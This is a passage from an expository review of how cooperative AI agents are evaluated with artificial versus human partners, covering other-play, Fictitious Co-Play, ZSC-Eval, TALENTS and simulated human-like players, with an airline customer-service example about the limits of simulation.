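Other-play shuffles the card colours differently for each partner during training, so the agents can't rely on private codes such as "a blue hint means discard your first card". All four methods look equally good when agents play with their training partners, and the differences appear only in cross-play.

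Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two bots. Half started with one bot and half with the other. Two different people played each shuffled deck, one with each bot, so that neither bot got easier cards. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot, which was trained with both additions, and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

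Cross-play had predicted the order correctly but not the size of the gap. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, about a point below the other-play group's average of 22.07. With people, the gap was 6.6 points, and 85% of the self-play bot's games ended early after three mistakes, compared with 45% for the other bot. The two cross-play scores come from different pools of partners, so they are not strictly comparable, but an evaluator who saw only those scores might reasonably have picked either bot.

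### Choosing which policies people should meet

Strouse and colleagues used artificial partners as a "cheap proxy" to decide which agents to test with people. In their game, Overcooked, two cooks try to deliver as much soup as possible in a small kitchen. Some of the agents they compared had trained with copies of themselves, others with a population that learned together, and others with an imitation of human players. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), trains an agent with 32 independently trained partners, each saved at three stages of learning, so that the agent also plays with beginners.

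The agents played with three kinds of unfamiliar partner: a second agent that imitated human players, 60 agents of varying design and skill, and untrained agents that acted almost at random. Testing one method with just the 60 agents took 15,000 games. The human study had 2,280 games, 20 for each participant. In each of the five kitchens, participants played with four agents drawn at random without repeats.

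FCP came first with all three kinds of artificial partner and with people. Without the partners saved early in training, its score with the imitation of human players fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7, and it also did significantly worse with real players.

People in the human study delivered about as much soup with the agent trained on imitations of humans as with the agent trained in a population, but they clearly preferred the agent trained on imitations as a partner. Delivery counts could not show that preference. Likewise, to learn whether customers would willingly use its agent again, the airline has to ask them.

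### Picking partners that demand different skills

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the artificial partners used to test agents are often too similar to those the agents trained with. Its method creates partners by rewarding agents for habits, such as fetching plates or standing still, in addition to the normal reward for soup. For each partner, it also trains a best response, an agent that learns to work only with that partner.

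The method then selects up to 30 partners whose best responses behave differently. Testing with two partners adds little if they have different habits but need the same help. To measure variety, Wang and colleagues describe each best response by how often it does various things, then compute the determinant of the table of similarities between the best responses. For two best responses with similarity s, on a scale where 1 means identical, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.96 at 0.2, so the method favours the less similar pair.

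An agent's score with each partner is divided by the best response's score with that partner. If an agent delivers six soups with a slow partner and the best response delivers eight, the agent scores 0.75. Without this step, the average across partners would mostly reflect results with the most capable ones.

To check the method, Wang and colleagues collected valid results from 145 people, who each played 14 one-minute rounds with seven agents in two kitchens, in random order. They compared the human ranking of five training methods with the rankings from three kinds of artificial partner. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the human ranking:

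| Artificial partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitations of human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In the Counter Circuit kitchen, tests with self-play partners swapped the methods that ranked first and fourth with people. Tests with imitations of human players were more accurate, but they also ranked the wrong method first.

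ZSC-Eval's results are less conclusive than they look because they cover only five methods in two kitchens. Plain self-play ranked last with every kind of partner, including people, so the comparison depends on the order of the other four. A random order of those four would exactly match the human order one time in 24. It would come within one swap of neighbours one time in six, and ZSC-Eval came no closer than that in the Coordination Ring. The imitations of human players came just as close in that kitchen. The evidence favours varied partners over self-play partners, but it doesn't establish how often ZSC-Eval would rank new agents correctly.

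### A win with people can hide an exception

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested TALENTS, an agent that guesses its partner's strategy from their moves and adapts during the game. In a mixed design, each of 119 participants played a four-minute round with each of three agents, but in only one of three kitchens. This kept the session short and avoided carry-over between kitchens, but it meant that comparisons between kitchens were also comparisons between different groups of people.

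TALENTS scored significantly higher than both of its rivals in tests with people. The statistics for this result correspond to about 86 participants, so it seems more than a quarter of the 119 were excluded from the analysis, probably because they were inactive or failed attention checks. An evaluator who needs 100 usable participants should recruit more than that.

With artificial partners, TALENTS also had the highest average, but it came last in one kitchen:

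| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best-response agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 461 | 418 | 387 |
| Hallway | 688 | 377 | 232 |
| Forced Coordination | 28 | 41 | 70 |

In Forced Coordination, the cooks work in separate rooms and have to pass things to each other. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent built to adapt to many kinds of partner does worse when the task requires fixed roles. Their main result with people combines all three kitchens, so it doesn't show whether this exception is real. Each kitchen had fewer than 30 usable participants, so even separate results would have clearly shown only a large reversal.

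### Where simulated players differ from real ones

Simmons and colleagues say that researchers rarely test directly how well cross-play rankings predict results with people. Their own study is meant to test this but has not yet taken place. So far, they have only compared simulated players with real ones.

They gave simulated players human-like limits, including delayed reactions, a pause between actions, and an inability to notice small changes in speed or tilt. Twenty people and 45 simulated players of each kind then played the same ten landings alone. These are some of the averages:

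| | People | Simulated, with limits | Simulated, without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Share of time with no control pressed | 45% | 31% | 45% |

Across 22 such measures, the energy distance to the human players was 4.1 with the limits and 7.4 without them. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.2 apart. The limits made the simulation more realistic overall, but they also made the simulated players too busy, and those players still corrected tilt more than twice as fast as a person does.

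The simulated players were also too similar to one another. The standard deviation of their main-engine presses was 49 milliseconds, compared with 171 for people. Too little variety is a particular problem for an evaluator looking for rare failures, because the simulation may not include anyone like the unusual users who trigger them.

The choice of simulated partners can also favour particular agents. Simmons and colleagues tested each agent with new partners created in the same way as its training partners, and then with partners created in other ways. Scores fell from 280 with the familiar kind to 233 with the others for FCP agents, and from 278 to 243 for agents trained with a population. Scores for agents trained with the human-like partners rose from 203 to 267, largely because the human-like partners were the hardest for all the agents. When the researchers compared this last group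 with each of the other two on partners unfamiliar to both, the differences were under five points and not significant.

The airline would face similar problems if it used a language model to simulate its customers. The simulated customers might answer every question immediately, never lose their temper, and phrase their requests much as the agent would. A few conversations with real people can correct the average score, as described earlier, but they can't supply the situations the simulation left out.

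Using simulated customers to choose which policies to test with people can also exclude good policies. If the airline tests 40 policies in simulation and gives only the best four to real customers, it may discover that one of the four works badly with people, but not that they would have preferred a policy it rejected. The studies above share this weakness to some extent, since most compare a new method that did well in simulation with a few established ones. The airline could also test two of the 36 rejected policies, chosen at random, with real customers. At half an hour per conversation and 50 conversations per policy, this would cost about $1,000 in pay. Repeating it in each round of testing would show how often simulation leads the airline to reject good policies.
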